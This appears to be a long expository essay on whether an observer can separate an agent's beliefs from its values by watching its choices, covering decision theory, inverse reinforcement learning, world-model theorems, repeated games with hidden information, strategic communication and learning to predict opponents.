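The commenter who answered the critic set two conditions. One was a rich environment, which might include bets on rain. If a dollar is worth the same to everyone wet or dry, Ana will pay up to 30 cents for a ticket that returns $1 if it rains, and Ben will pay up to 60. Offering them the ticket at any price between those two will then distinguish them, because only Ben will buy it. But Cleo will also pay only 30 cents if rain halves the value she places on money and everything else, and dry weather raises that value by three-quarters. Her price equals her risk-neutral probability of rain, which differs from the probability she believes.

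Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane showed in 1990 that the probability inferred from an agent's choices can depend on which currency is assumed to have a constant value. In a version that Baccelli describes, a franc trades for one mark if some event happens and for half a mark if it doesn't. An agent is indifferent between winning a franc if the event happens and winning a franc if it doesn't. Someone who assumes that francs have a constant value will infer that the agent gives the event a probability of 1/2. In marks, the same agent is indifferent between winning one mark if the event happens and half a mark if it doesn't. Someone who assumes that marks have a constant value will infer a probability of 1/3, and nothing in the agent's choices favours either assumption.

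Adding more choices of the same kind is therefore useless, however rich the environment, but it helps to find something in which the agent has no stake. Tsakas imagines that the husband is in a drug trial, and that his wife knows he is equally likely to get the drug or a placebo. Once she knows whether he has recovered, she doesn't care which he took. So we can offer her two tickets that each pay $1 if he took the placebo, one valid only if he recovers and the other only if he doesn't. In each case a dollar has a fixed value to her, so the prices she will pay reveal her real probabilities.

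Suppose the wife pays 20 cents for the ticket that is valid if her husband recovers and 60 cents for the ticket that is valid if he doesn't. If r is her probability that he recovers, then 0.2r + 0.6(1 − r) must equal the 0.5 chance of a placebo, so r is 0.25. Her probability that he recovers on the placebo is then 0.25 × 0.2 / 0.5, or 10 per cent. A placebo doesn't affect his recovery, so this was also her probability before the trial. *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities* (Tsakas, 2022) shows that a doctor's prediction can replace the drug if the wife knows there is a 50 per cent chance that the doctor is a charlatan.

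The method replaces a doubtful assumption about her values with a much safer one, but the observer also has to know that she accepts the 50 per cent figure, and someone has to offer her those unusual tickets. Two agents who only watch each other would have to wait for such choices to arise by chance.

Other economists have used hypothetical choices, such as which insurance an agent would buy if the chance of recovery were exactly 50 per cent. *On the Determination of Subjective Probability by Choices* compares two sets of axioms for agents whose values depend on the state, and finds that only one yields a unique probability. Even when an agent's preferences look the same in every state, that probability can differ from the one the standard method gives.

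### Agents who can influence what happens

The economist Jacques Drèze noticed in 1961 that an agent's choices reveal more if it can affect which state occurs. Consider a shopkeeper who can, at no cost, reduce the chance of a fire from 5 per cent to 1 per cent, and who does so or not depending on her insurance. Someone who wants to explain her choices with different beliefs must multiply the probability of a fire by some number x and the probability of no fire by some number y. The values of the two states can absorb these changes only if x and y are the same whether or not she takes care. Both sets of probabilities must still add up to one, so

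0.05x + 0.95y = 1 and 0.01x + 0.99y = 1.

The only solution is x = y = 1, so no other explanation works. For rain, which nobody can influence, there is only one equation, and it has infinitely many solutions.

Baccelli proves the general version, assuming that the agent can bring about at least as many independent sets of probabilities as there are states, and that an outcome's value doesn't depend on which action produced it. Baccelli adds that some agents who violate expected utility are easier to read for the same reason. An agent that judges each option by the worst of several probability distributions uses different probabilities for different options, which can give an observer the extra equations. Expected-utility maximisers who can't influence the state, such as two perfect Bayesians watching the sky, never provide these equations.

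### Whether simple values help

The commenter's other condition was that the agents have fairly simple utility functions. Ana's values are simpler than Cleo's, because a single number describes how much an umbrella of a given weight annoys her. An observer who prefers simple explanations will therefore conclude that the agent believes there is a 30 per cent chance of rain, which is wrong if the agent is Cleo. The same kind of mistake can happen with ordinary values like those of the woman with the paralysed husband, since the simplest reading of her insurance decision would overstate her hopes. It also isn't always clear which explanation is simplest, as the francs and marks show.

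Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018) that simplicity helps even less if the observer also has to work out how rational the agent is. Ana might be perfectly rational and want only to do what she does. She might want the opposite and always choose the worst action by her own standards. Or she might follow a fixed rule and want nothing. Any correct explanation must contain enough information to reproduce her behaviour, and these three contain little more than that. A sensible explanation therefore cannot be much simpler, and one that included realistic human biases would probably be more complicated.

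An observer who knows that Ana is fully rational can rule out that she is perverse or wants nothing. It can't rule out that she values her own actions for their own sake, unless it assumes that she cares only about outcomes. Even with that assumption, it can't rule out any rescaled version of her.

Inverse reinforcement learning is the task of inferring an agent's goals from its behaviour. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey of methods for this task, describes an agent by its discount factor, its rewards and its beliefs about the effects of its actions. Many combinations of the three produce the same behaviour, so researchers usually assume some of them to infer the rest. If the observer assumes that the agent's beliefs are correct, it can learn about the rewards. According to the survey, watching the agent in two sufficiently different environments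 then determines the rewards up to a constant.

An observer that knows an agent's rewards can learn about its beliefs from its actions. The survey describes researchers who did this with professional tennis players. A server presumably wants to win the game, so the researchers could use the direction of each serve and the score to infer how the player thinks different serves affect the chance of winning. Two agents can learn about each other's beliefs this way if each knows what the other wants. Neither can start by assuming that the other's beliefs are correct, because that would rule out disagreement between them.

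Even correct beliefs may leave the rewards uncertain. For example, an agent might get a bonus whenever it enters a room and lose the same amount whenever it leaves. If it always finishes outside, the bonuses cancel out and don't change which plans are best. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) works out which differences in reward can't be detected from various kinds of data. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also considers observers who make mistaken assumptions about the agent. A small mistake about how the agent discounts the future, or what it thinks its actions do, can lead to large errors about what it wants.

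### Inferring beliefs and desires together

People infer beliefs and values together from actions all the time. In 2017, Chris Baker and three colleagues studied how they do it, using animations of a hungry student on a campus where food trucks park in two places. The trucks sell Korean, Lebanese or Mexican food. In one scene, the student can see the Korean truck in the nearer place, but a building hides the other place. The student walks past the Korean truck, looks around the corner, sees the Lebanese truck and goes back to the Korean one.

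There are six ways to rank the three trucks. A student who liked Korean food best would have stopped at once, and one who liked Lebanese food better than Korean would have stayed at the Lebanese truck. The only ranking left is Mexican, Korean, Lebanese, although the Mexican truck never appears. The student must also have thought it might be around the corner. If the effort of the extra walk offset a tenth of what the student would gain by having Mexican food instead of Korean, the student gave the Mexican truck a probability of at least 10 per cent. An observer can therefore infer the full ranking from the path, but only a lower limit on that probability.

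Baker and colleagues built a Bayesian model of this reasoning that allows for some mistakes by the student. People who watched the animations judged the student's beliefs and desires much as the model did, with a closer match for desires. But the inference depends on knowing what the student can see, assuming that the student's taste in food doesn't depend on where the trucks are, and starting with a limited list of possible beliefs and desires. Without those assumptions, the same actions could also be explained by the student just wanting a walk.

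### Recovering an agent's model from its goals

If an observer can choose the agent's goals, it can recover the agent's beliefs in much more detail. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves this for an agent that is good at a wide range of tasks with many steps. For example, an experimenter could ask an agent to try to jump a stream 100 times, and to commit with its first move to succeeding either at most k times or more than k times. Both results achieve the goal equally well, so the agent's only reason to choose one is that it is more likely. If the agent switches from "more than k" to "at most k" when k reaches 30, it is acting as if each jump succeeds about 30 per cent of the time.

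Let p be the real probability that an action has a given result, and p̂ the estimate that the experimenter gets from the agent's choices. If the agent's chance of achieving any goal of up to n steps is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, then

|p̂ − p| ≤ √(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For p = 0.3 and a perfect agent, the estimate is off by at most 6.5 percentage points with goals of 100 steps, and by at most 0.65 points with goals of 10,000 steps. If the agent has only half the best possible chance of reaching its goals, the maximum error for 100 steps rises to 9.2 points.

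This supports a version of the strong claim, though not the commenter's. Two agents that are good at long tasks in the same world must both act on roughly accurate models of it, so their models must be similar. But they agree because each has learned about the world, and would agree even if they had never met. Richens and colleagues also caution that finding a model implicit in an agent's behavior doesn't show that the agent uses it to plan.

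A variant of the theorem covers agents whose beliefs may be false. It assumes only that the agent acts nearly optimally according to its own model, and the same procedure then recovers that model with the same error bound. The observer must still know the agent's goals. *Math for AI safety* (2026) notes that recovering the goals and the model together is impossible even in principle without further assumptions.

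Richens and colleagues prove that an agent that cares only about what happens immediately after its next action reveals nothing about its beliefs, because its choices can be optimal whatever the probabilities are. They also trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the average error of the recovered model still shrank in proportion to 1/√n.

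An earlier theorem by Richens and Everitt (2024) concerns changes to the environment instead of new goals. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) summarises it as showing that an agent that performs well under a wide range of interventions must have learned an approximate causal model. Handling interventions requires more knowledge than pursuing new goals does. If two things always occur together, an agent can predict one from the other without knowing which causes which, but it needs to know this once someone interferes with one of them.

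Several 2026 papers weaken the assumptions of the 2025 result. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends it to agents that can't see everything and that choose partly at random, as long as they achieve more than half the best possible chance of success. It also shows that goals with only two alternatives are enough, and that the error then shrinks faster, roughly in proportion to (log n)/n. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) requires good performance only on average. An agent that does well across many bets on future observations can only rarely choose the worse side, except when the odds are close to even.

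Better agents also seem to have better models in practice. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (2026) extracts models from agents trained to move a simulated robot arm to one of four kinds of target. The agents' scores had a rank correlation of −0.98 with the errors in their models. However, the method uses the agent's internal estimates of how good each action is, which another agent can't see just by watching it act.

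An agent that watches another usually can't set the other's goals, and sees it pursue only a few. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) points out that behaviour that is best for a single goal contains only part of the information about the environment. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) shows that an observer who overestimates the agent's competence may recover a model that makes the agent's behaviour look sensible but doesn't match the world.

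### Predicting an agent in a new situation

Even an observer who knows what an agent wants, and that it has correct beliefs about familiar situations, may be unable to predict what it will do in a new one. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) gives the example of a medical AI that chooses between two treatments. The AI knows that treatment X has worked for 40 per cent of patients and treatment Y for 60 per cent. It now has to treat patients who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure at a level that 40 per cent of earlier patients had naturally. Two models of the disease fit all the earlier data equally well.

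| Patients | Treatment X works | Treatment Y works |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier patients, on both models | 40% | 60% |
| Patients on the drug, on the first model | 20% | 80% |
| Patients on the drug, on the second model | 80% | 40% |

The AI will choose Y if it uses the first model and X if it uses the second, and its actions so far don't show which it uses. Across all the models that fit the data, the AI's estimate of Y's advantage over X could be anywhere from −40 to +80 percentage points.

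An observer can rule out a choice when the new situation was already common. Suppose 90 per cent of earlier patients had that blood pressure naturally. Of all earlier patients, 80 per cent had that blood pressure and recovered on Y, and 20 per cent had it and recovered on X. Whatever the drug does to the remaining 10 per cent, Y will work for at least 80 per cent of patients and X for at most 30, so the AI will choose Y. But if the AI learns that something about its patients will change and the observer doesn't know how, the observer can't use past behaviour to rule out any choice.

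All this assumes the observer knows what the AI is trying to achieve. If the AI has its own idea of health and the observer doesn't know how that idea relates to recovery, the estimated advantage of Y could be anything from −100 to +100 points. If the observer knows that at least 90 per cent of the recoveries also count as recoveries by the AI's standard, the range in the original example narrows only to −64 to +82. Uncertainty about the AI's values therefore adds to uncertainty about its beliefs, but knowing the values doesn't remove that uncertainty.

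### Learning from an umbrella without knowing why someone carries it

The weak claim has better support than any of these methods because it doesn't require separating beliefs from values. Suppose B has watched A for 100 days. It rained on 24 of the 30 days when A carried an umbrella and on 7 of the other 70, so B can expect rain on about 80 per cent of umbrella days and 10 per cent of the rest. A carried the umbrella on 77 per cent of wet days and 9 per cent of dry ones, so seeing it multiplies the odds of rain by about 8.9. Suppose B's own evidence on a similar day puts the chance of rain at 50 per cent, and that evidence is independent of A's given the weather. Seeing the umbrella then raises the chance to about 90 per cent.

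It makes no difference whether A thinks like Ana, Ben or Cleo. A might enjoy getting wet and carry an umbrella only when expecting a dry day. Rain would then be rarer on umbrella days, and B could learn just as much from the umbrella by treating it as a sign of dry weather. The best answer to the critic is that B needs a record of what followed A's actions but does not need to know what A wanted.

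But B may learn from A without coming to share A's belief. If A dislikes getting soaked as much as Ana does, A might carry the umbrella while giving rain a probability of only 30 per cent, even though it rains on 80 per cent of the days when A does this. B, having counted how often it rained on those days, would put the probability at 80 per cent. Their forecasts would converge if A kept count too, as the forecasts of any forecasters who avoid unlimited losses must.

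A record of outcomes can also be used to test what an agent says it believes, and *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) proposes such a test for language models. If an agent acts only on its stated belief, then among the days when it says the chance of rain is 30 per cent, it should be no more likely to carry an umbrella on the wet days than on the dry ones. If it is more likely to, its actions reflect something that its stated belief leaves out. The test works for any utility function that stays the same from day to day. Passing it doesn't prove that the agent is sincere, because a statement can contain all the information the agent acts on and still give a different probability from the one the agent believes.

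The umbrella record becomes less reliable when A's circumstances change. Suppose A rates the harm of a soaking at 10 and the nuisance of carrying an umbrella at 3, so A carries one whenever the chance of rain is above 30 per cent. Then A buys an expensive suit and minds a soaking twice as much, which lowers the threshold to 15 per cent. Rain will now follow the umbrella less often, and B will overestimate the chance of rain until B has built up a new record. To correct for the suit immediately, B would need to know how A weighs a soaking against carrying an umbrella, and what chance of rain A had been acting on.

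B can't build up a record of facts that nobody ever observes. Suppose A wears an amulet against curses on 30 days out of 100. A may think curses are fairly likely on those days, or may think they are very unlikely but dread them. B never finds out whether there was a curse, so B can't check how often the amulet was needed. Unless B knows how much A dreads a curse, B can't infer from the amulet how likely A thinks a curse is, or how likely B should think it is.

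## When the watched agent gains by hiding what it knows

B's record of A's umbrellas is reliable partly because A doesn't mind being watched. An agent that is worse off when others learn from its actions has a reason to act differently to hide what it knows. In the 1960s, Aumann and the mathematician Michael Maschler studied how much of its knowledge such an agent should use. According to *On repeated zero-sum games with incomplete information and asymptotically bounded values* (2015), their theory began as reports to the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency.

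The following story fits the payoffs of a basic example in *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information* (Renault, 2018). Two warehouses, one north and one south, are full of sealed bags. One warehouse holds silver and the other holds sand. A fair coin toss decided which, and only a thief knows the result. Every night the thief tries one warehouse and a guard watches one. If they choose different warehouses, the thief gets away with a bag. The guard always learns which warehouse the thief tried, but not whether a missing bag held silver. Each stolen bag of silver adds 1 to the thief's payoff and subtracts 1 from the guard's, while sand changes neither. Both care only about their average payoff over an endless run of nights.

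| | Guard watches south | Guard watches north |
|---|---|---|
| Thief tries north | 1 if the silver is in the north, otherwise 0 | 0 |
| Thief tries south | 0 | 1 if the silver is in the south, otherwise 0 |

Both agents are perfect Bayesians with a common prior, and each knows the other's very simple utility function. This case is a good counterexample, which the commenter who expected beliefs to converge had asked doubters to provide.

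### Why the thief should ignore what it knows

Suppose the thief goes straight to the silver. On the first night, the thief has an even chance of finding the guard elsewhere. But the guard sees where the thief went, infers where the silver is and watches that warehouse from then on, so the thief never gets another bag of silver.

Now suppose the thief ignores what it knows. Let p be the guard's probability that the silver is in the north, and let x be the thief's chance of going north each night, wherever the silver is. If the guard watches south, the thief expects p × x bags of silver. If the guard watches north, the thief expects (1 − p) × (1 − x). The guard will choose whichever is lower, so the thief does best to make them equal by setting x = 1 − p. The thief then expects p(1 − p) bags a night. The guard can keep the thief from expecting more by watching north with probability p, because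 a trip in either direction then yields p(1 − p).

At p = 1/2, the thief tosses a coin every night to choose between north and south, and averages a quarter of a bag. The guard sees it go each way half the time, wherever the silver is, and so learns nothing. The thief is certain where the silver is, but the guard's belief stays at 1/2 forever. Aumann's theorem doesn't apply, because the guard never finds out whether the thief's posterior is 0 or 1. The argument that agents come to act alike because each could copy the other doesn't apply either, because the guard wants the opposite of what the thief wants.

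Even a small use of the secret eventually loses the thief more than it gains. If the thief picks the silver with probability 60 per cent on the first night, its expected haul that night rises from 0.25 to 0.30. The guard then believes with probability 60 per cent that the silver is in the warehouse the thief tried. If the thief goes back to ignoring its knowledge, it can secure only 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 a night, which is 0.01 less than before. After five such nights it has lost the 0.05 it gained on the first, and its losses keep growing after that.

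The thief has reason to keep the secret only while it will help with later thefts. If both knew which night was the last, the thief would go straight to the silver that night. The secret also lasts only if the guard never sees what the thief took. If the guard learned each morning whether a missing bag had held silver, the first theft would reveal the secret, however randomly the thief behaved.

### How much an informed player should reveal

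In other games, an informed player does better to reveal something. Let u(p) be the average payoff it can secure by ignoring its knowledge when its opponent gives one of two states a probability of p. It could instead make an opening move that depends on the state, then ignore its knowledge from then on. Suppose this move takes the opponent's probability to p₁ with chance λ and to p₂ with chance 1 − λ. Bayes' rule requires these to average to p, and the informed player can bring about any pair that does. It then earns

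λ × u(p₁) + (1 − λ) × u(p₂).

On a graph of u, this is the height at p of a straight line joining two points on the curve. The greatest heights the informed player can reach this way form the concave envelope of u, written cav u, which is the lowest curve that never dips below u and never bends upwards. Aumann and Maschler proved that the informed player can guarantee an average of cav u(p) in the endless game, and that its opponent can prevent it from averaging more.

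The thief's curve, p(1 − p), is an arch, so a straight line joining any two of its points lies below the curve between them. The envelope is therefore the curve itself, and the thief gains nothing by revealing information.

To see why the thief can't do better, suppose the guard knows the thief's strategy and plays the best response to its current belief p each night. As in Aaronson's limit on how long agreement takes, each change of belief raises the average of the squared belief. If the belief starts at 1/2, the squares of all its changes can therefore add up to at most 1/4 on average. This means the guard should expect its belief to change by ten percentage points or more on at most 25 nights, however long the game lasts. On nights when the belief barely changes, the thief must be acting nearly as it would if the silver were elsewhere, so it can earn little more than u(p). Renault shows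 that the thief's average over T nights can't exceed 1/4 + 1/√T, which is 0.26 for 10,000 nights.

The guard can do as well in the long run without knowing the thief's strategy or having any belief about the silver. It keeps two ledgers of its losses, one assuming the silver is in the north and the other assuming it is in the south. When only one ledger averages more than a quarter of a bag a night, the guard watches that warehouse. When both do, it watches each with a probability proportional to the amount by which that warehouse's average exceeds a quarter. A theorem by David Blackwell implies that neither average can stay above a quarter by any fixed amount. So an observer who saw the guard playing perfectly couldn't infer that it had learned anything about where the silver was.

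### Games in which it pays to reveal more

An agent can act openly if it loses nothing when others learn what it knows. Suppose a driver takes one of two roads each day. Each road has a speed camera, but only one camera works, and only the driver knows which. An officer switches on one camera a day and fines the driver $1 if that camera works and the driver passes it. If the driver ignores what it knows, it pays p(1 − p) dollars a day on average, or 25 cents at even odds. If it always takes the road with the broken camera, it pays nothing. The officer then learns on the first day which camera works but can't use that knowledge to fine the driver. Here u(p) is −p(1 − p), which is zero at both ends and negative in between, so the envelope is the flat line at zero and full revelation is best for the driver.

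In another of Renault's examples, the informed player does best by revealing part of what it knows. The states, *a* and *b*, are equally likely, and the table shows what the informed player wins from its opponent.

| State | Informed player's move | Opponent plays left | Opponent plays middle | Opponent plays right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | top | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| *a* | bottom | 4 | 0 | −2 |
| *b* | top | 0 | 4 | −2 |
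| *b* | bottom | 0 | 4 | 2 |

If the informed player reveals the state, the opponent plays middle in state *a* or left in state *b*, and the informed player gets zero. If the informed player reveals nothing, the opponent plays right, and the informed player's wins and losses average zero.

The informed player can average 1 by choosing a row once and keeping to it forever. It picks top with probability 3/4 in state *a* and 1/4 in state *b*. An opponent who sees top becomes 75 per cent sure of state *a*. The opponent then loses 3 on average by playing left, and 1 by playing middle or right. Seeing bottom has the same effect with the states reversed. The opponent's belief never changes again, although the informed player knows the state. In one game out of four, the opponent ends up 75 per cent sure of the wrong state, and it knows this could happen.

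### What the theorem assumes

*A 2-Person Game with Lack of Information on 1½ Sides*, by Sorin and Zamir (1985), shows that the game may have no value if the informed player doesn't know what its opponent believes. Having no value means that the most the informed player can guarantee itself is less than the lowest payoff its opponent can hold it to. The same can happen when each player has a secret. In an example by Mertens and Zamir that Renault describes, one player can guarantee itself no more than −1/4, and the other can't guarantee to keep that player's payoff below 0.

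*Repeated Games with Lack of Information and SR players* finds that if everyone sees all past actions, the informed player earns the same against a series of opponents who each play once as against a single long-lived opponent. For example, a new guard every night, with a logbook of the thief's visits, would do no better than the same guard every night.

*The Maxmin Value of Repeated Games with Incomplete Information on One Side* (Castellon Koltun, Lehrer and Solan, 2025) extends part of the theorem to any payoff that depends only on long-run behaviour, such as whether an average stays above some threshold. The informed player can still guarantee cav u(p) and no more, and it needs to reveal information only once, at the start. Delay wouldn't help, because the opponent could wait until the information was out, and the payoff wouldn't depend on anything that happened before then. But the opponent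 may no longer have a single strategy that, like the guard's ledgers, works against everything the informed player might do.

### When interests differ only slightly

The thief and the guard want exactly opposite things. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, analysed cases in which interests partly agree. In their model, an informed agent sends a message to another, who then takes an action that affects both.

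Suppose an engineer knows what a repair will cost, and a council thinks every figure from $0 to $1 million is equally likely. The engineer sends a report, and the council then sets a budget. The council wants the budget to equal the true cost, but the engineer wants it to be $50,000 higher, so the engineer's bias is 1/20 of the range. Each side's loss is the square of the gap between the budget that is set and the one it wants.

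The engineer can't credibly report an exact figure. If the council believed the figure, the engineer would add $50,000, and if the council subtracted $50,000, the engineer would add more. Crawford and Sobel proved that in equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its strategy alone, the engineer in effect reports only which of several ranges the cost falls in. Kono and Kandori's *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"* (2021) corrects the proof that such equilibria exist but leaves the theorem unchanged.

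The council's best response to a range is to budget for its midpoint. An engineer whose figure lies on the border between two ranges must be indifferent between the two budgets, so the figure plus $50,000 must be halfway between them. If the borders are m₀, m₁ and m₂, and the bias is b, then

m₂ − m₁ = (m₁ − m₀) + 4b.

Each range must therefore be $200,000 wider than the one below it. With three ranges, these differences take up $200,000 + $400,000 = $600,000 of the $1 million total, and the remaining $400,000 is split equally among the ranges. With four, the differences would add up to $1.2 million, which is more than the total. So there can be at most three distinct messages: below $133,000, from $133,000 to $467,000, and above $467,000. The council responds with budgets of $67,000, $300,000 and $733,000.

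| Extra money the engineer wants | Most messages that can survive | Council's typical error (root mean square) |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 7 | $57,000 |
| $50,000 | 3 | $126,000 |
| $100,000 | 2 | $176,000 |
| $250,000 | 1 | $289,000 |

With a bias of $250,000, the only remaining message covers every possible cost, so the council learns nothing. The table is for the case where the two sides use as many messages as they can. They may use fewer, since a council that ignores all reports gives the engineer no reason to make them informative. Crawford and Sobel showed, under some further assumptions, that both sides would prefer the equilibrium with the most messages if they could choose before the engineer learned the cost. In that equilibrium, the council does better as the engineer's preferences come closer to its own.

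Unlike the thief, the engineer doesn't benefit from the council's ignorance. If the engineer could commit to reporting the exact cost, every budget would be $50,000 less than the engineer wanted, and its average loss would be about a seventh of what it is with three messages. The rest of the loss occurs because the council knows the engineer would exaggerate if believed.

### When nobody gains by misleading anyone

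Agents in the models of social learning lack the thief's motive for secrecy, because one agent's action never affects another's payoff. But patient agents may still give up something now to learn more from others later. Migrow (2022), in *Strategic Observational Learning*, studies a simple model of this kind. If the agents' signals are symmetric, they can do no better than to act as if only the present mattered. If the signals are asymmetric and the game never ends, there is no equilibrium in which all the agents act that way, however little they care about the future.

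Patience can even lead agents to hide what they know from others who want the same thing. Mossel and colleagues give an example in which a large crowd of commoners watches only a "mad king", who learns from a court and, through a regent, from a bigger bureaucracy. In the first two rounds, the commoners all choose the same fixed action whatever their signals, because if any of them did otherwise, the king would pick one action forever and they would learn nothing more from him. By the third round, the king is copying the well-informed regent, and from then on the commoners copy the king. They all end up acting alike, but nobody ever uses the crowd's evidence, so the chance that they are all wrong doesn't shrink as the crowd grows. If the commoners had cared little enough about the future, they would have acted on their own signals, and a large crowd would very probably have settled on the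 right action. Mossel and colleagues couldn't establish whether the king would have any reason to carry out his threat.

Agents who use such manoeuvres still eventually agree on actions. Like the guard's beliefs, an agent's beliefs can move only a limited amount in total, so eventually anything it might still learn is worth less than what it would lose by taking a worse action. The theorems that make this precise all concern equilibria among agents who want the same thing and whose payoffs don't depend on each other's actions, but their other assumptions differ.

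| Result | Further assumptions | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Rosenberg and colleagues | One agent watches the other | Any action the watched agent takes infinitely often is also optimal for the watcher, given all it eventually learns |
| Mossel and colleagues, on agreement | Two equally likely states and two actions; independent signals that vary so finely that any exact initial belief has probability zero; a chain of watching from every agent to every other | All agents take the same action, or the same set of actions, infinitely often |
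| Mossel and colleagues, on learning | As above, plus a large network, a cap on how many others anyone watches, and a cap on the length of the chain back from the watched to the watcher | All agents very probably settle on the right action |
| Huang and colleagues | New signals of limited strength every round; a different best action in each state; a chain of watching from every agent to every other | All agents learn the truth |

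Only the last of these results brings the agents' beliefs together in general, and in that case each agent could have learned the truth alone. When new evidence stops arriving, even agents who wish each other well may have no reason to resolve a difference in their beliefs. In the example with the 25-cent ticket, agent 1 stayed at 1/3 and agent 2 at 1/2, and both kept buying. If they had agreed on a code beforehand, agent 1 could have shown that state 4 was false by declining once, at an expected cost of about eight cents. Agent 2 would have moved to 1/3 and kept buying the ticket, so the signal would not have improved either agent's decisions.

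## Whether each agent can learn to predict the other, and what neither ever tests

A code like that works only if agent 2 knows what agent 1 means by declining. Agents who start as strangers have to learn this by watching, so each needs a prior over the ways the other might behave. But each agent's behaviour depends on its own prior about the other, and Bayes' rule doesn't ensure that either prior allows for how the other agent actually behaves. If agent 1 gives probability zero to the way agent 2 actually behaves, watching agent 2 will never persuade agent 1 of it.

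### What a grain of truth guarantees

A prior contains a grain of truth if it gives positive probability to the other agent's actual strategy, meaning its plan for every possible history of play. In *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, Kalai and Lehrer (1993) studied agents who play the same game repeatedly. Each agent knows its own payoffs, sees every move and plays a best reply to its beliefs. They showed that if both priors contain a grain of truth, each agent's forecasts of the other's moves eventually become accurate, and play comes to resemble a Nash equilibrium, in which no agent could gain by changing its strategy alone. The agents may start from different priors, and neither has to know the other's payoffs.

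A grain of truth meets the condition of Blackwell and Dubins's theorem, so the agents' forecasts become accurate. Play then approaches an equilibrium, because each agent chooses a best reply to a forecast that is almost right. This version of the strong claim needs no common prior, but it covers only what the agents will see each other do.

*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) illustrates the condition with a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two agents choose whether to cooperate or defect. For example, each might get $3 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets $5 and the other gets nothing. The agents consider only "trigger" strategies. Under such a strategy, an agent cooperates until a planned round or until the other defects, then defects forever. An agent may also plan never to defect first.

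Suppose A is 90 per cent sure that B plans to start defecting in round 10, and gives nearly all the remaining probability to B never defecting first. A values each round's payoff at 90 per cent of the one before. Defecting in round 9 is then worth a total of $14 to A. Cooperating until B defects is worth $11.10 if B defects in round 10 and $30 if B never does, which averages about $13. So A defects in round 9, which is also a trigger strategy. Whatever an agent believes about which trigger strategy it faces, one of its best replies is a trigger strategy too. If both agents give every trigger strategy some probability, both have a grain of truth.

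The list is very short, though. It leaves out tit-for-tat, the strategy of cooperating first and then copying the other agent's last move. Leike and colleagues note that if tit-for-tat were added, the list would no longer contain all the best replies. For example, an agent that thinks the other might forgive a defection could do best by defecting and later returning to cooperation, which no trigger strategy allows. The grain of truth problem is to find a large set of strategies that still contains the best replies of agents who consider every strategy in the set possible.

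### Two predictors who can't both be right

The game of matching pennies shows why large sets cause trouble. In each round, A and B each show heads or tails. A wins if the coins match, and B wins if they differ. If A can predict B's move, A will show the same side, and if B can predict A's move, B will show the opposite side. So when both agents choose by fixed rules, they can't both predict correctly, because their moves would have to be both the same and different.

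Agents that try to predict each other by running each other's programs never finish, because A's simulation of B includes B's simulation of A, and so on. In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) compare this regress to a scene in *The Princess Bride* in which a man tries to work out which of two cups his opponent has poisoned by asking what the opponent would expect him to think.

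Suppose B's best reply isn't among the strategies A considers. As Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) explain in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, adding it to A's list doesn't help. The addition changes A's beliefs and may change A's best reply, which may then be missing from B's list. If B adds that reply, B's own best reply may change in turn.

John Nachbar showed in 1997 that the difficulty is general. In matching pennies, suppose A's best reply to its beliefs is a rule with no randomness. B could apply A's rule to find A's next move, then show the opposite face. If A's prior gave this strategy any probability, A would learn to predict it and start matching B's coins. But A can never match B's coins, because B always shows the opposite of what A's rule picks. So A's prior must give this strategy probability zero, even though it is just A's own rule with heads and tails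 swapped. Putnam used the same trick in his argument about forecasting rules.

Nachbar's full result also covers strategies that involve chance. As Wyeth and colleagues present it, no set of strategies can meet four conditions at once in games like matching pennies:

- Each agent learns to predict any opponent whose strategy is in the set.
- Simple changes to a strategy, such as swapping heads and tails, give another strategy in the set.
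- The set always contains a nearly best reply.
- For every strategy in the set that uses chance, the set has a deterministic one that only makes moves to which the first gives at least some fixed probability.

Dean Foster and Peyton Young found another obstacle in 2001. A has to randomise to be unpredictable, but an expected-utility maximiser has no reason to randomise unless heads and tails have exactly the same expected payoff. Suppose a match on heads pays A $1.003 and a match on tails pays $1. A is then indifferent only if it thinks B will show heads with probability 1/2.003, or about 49.925 per cent. B doesn't know about the extra 0.3 cents and has no reason to show heads with that probability. If chance draws such small bonuses from a continuous range, the agents will almost never be exactly indifferent, so they won't randomise. They then can't both predict each other and respond optimally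 to their predictions. Foster and Young proved that for almost every draw, the agents neither learn to predict each other nor approach a Nash equilibrium.

Kalai and Lehrer's theorem assumes that both priors contain a grain of truth. The two impossibility results show how hard that condition is to meet, but they don't contradict the theorem.

### An oracle that can answer questions about itself

The first large set of strategies with a grain of truth relies on a reflective oracle, an imaginary device introduced in 2015. An agent can ask it questions such as "Given this history, is this program more than 60 per cent likely to output 1?" The program may itself consult the oracle. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is above the stated figure and no if it is below. If the two are equal, it may answer at random.

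The oracle's random answers prevent a paradox. A program could ask the oracle whether the program itself is more likely to output 1 or 0, then output whichever the oracle called less likely. If the oracle always gave the same answer, that answer would be false. To be consistent, the oracle must give each answer half the time, so the program outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2.

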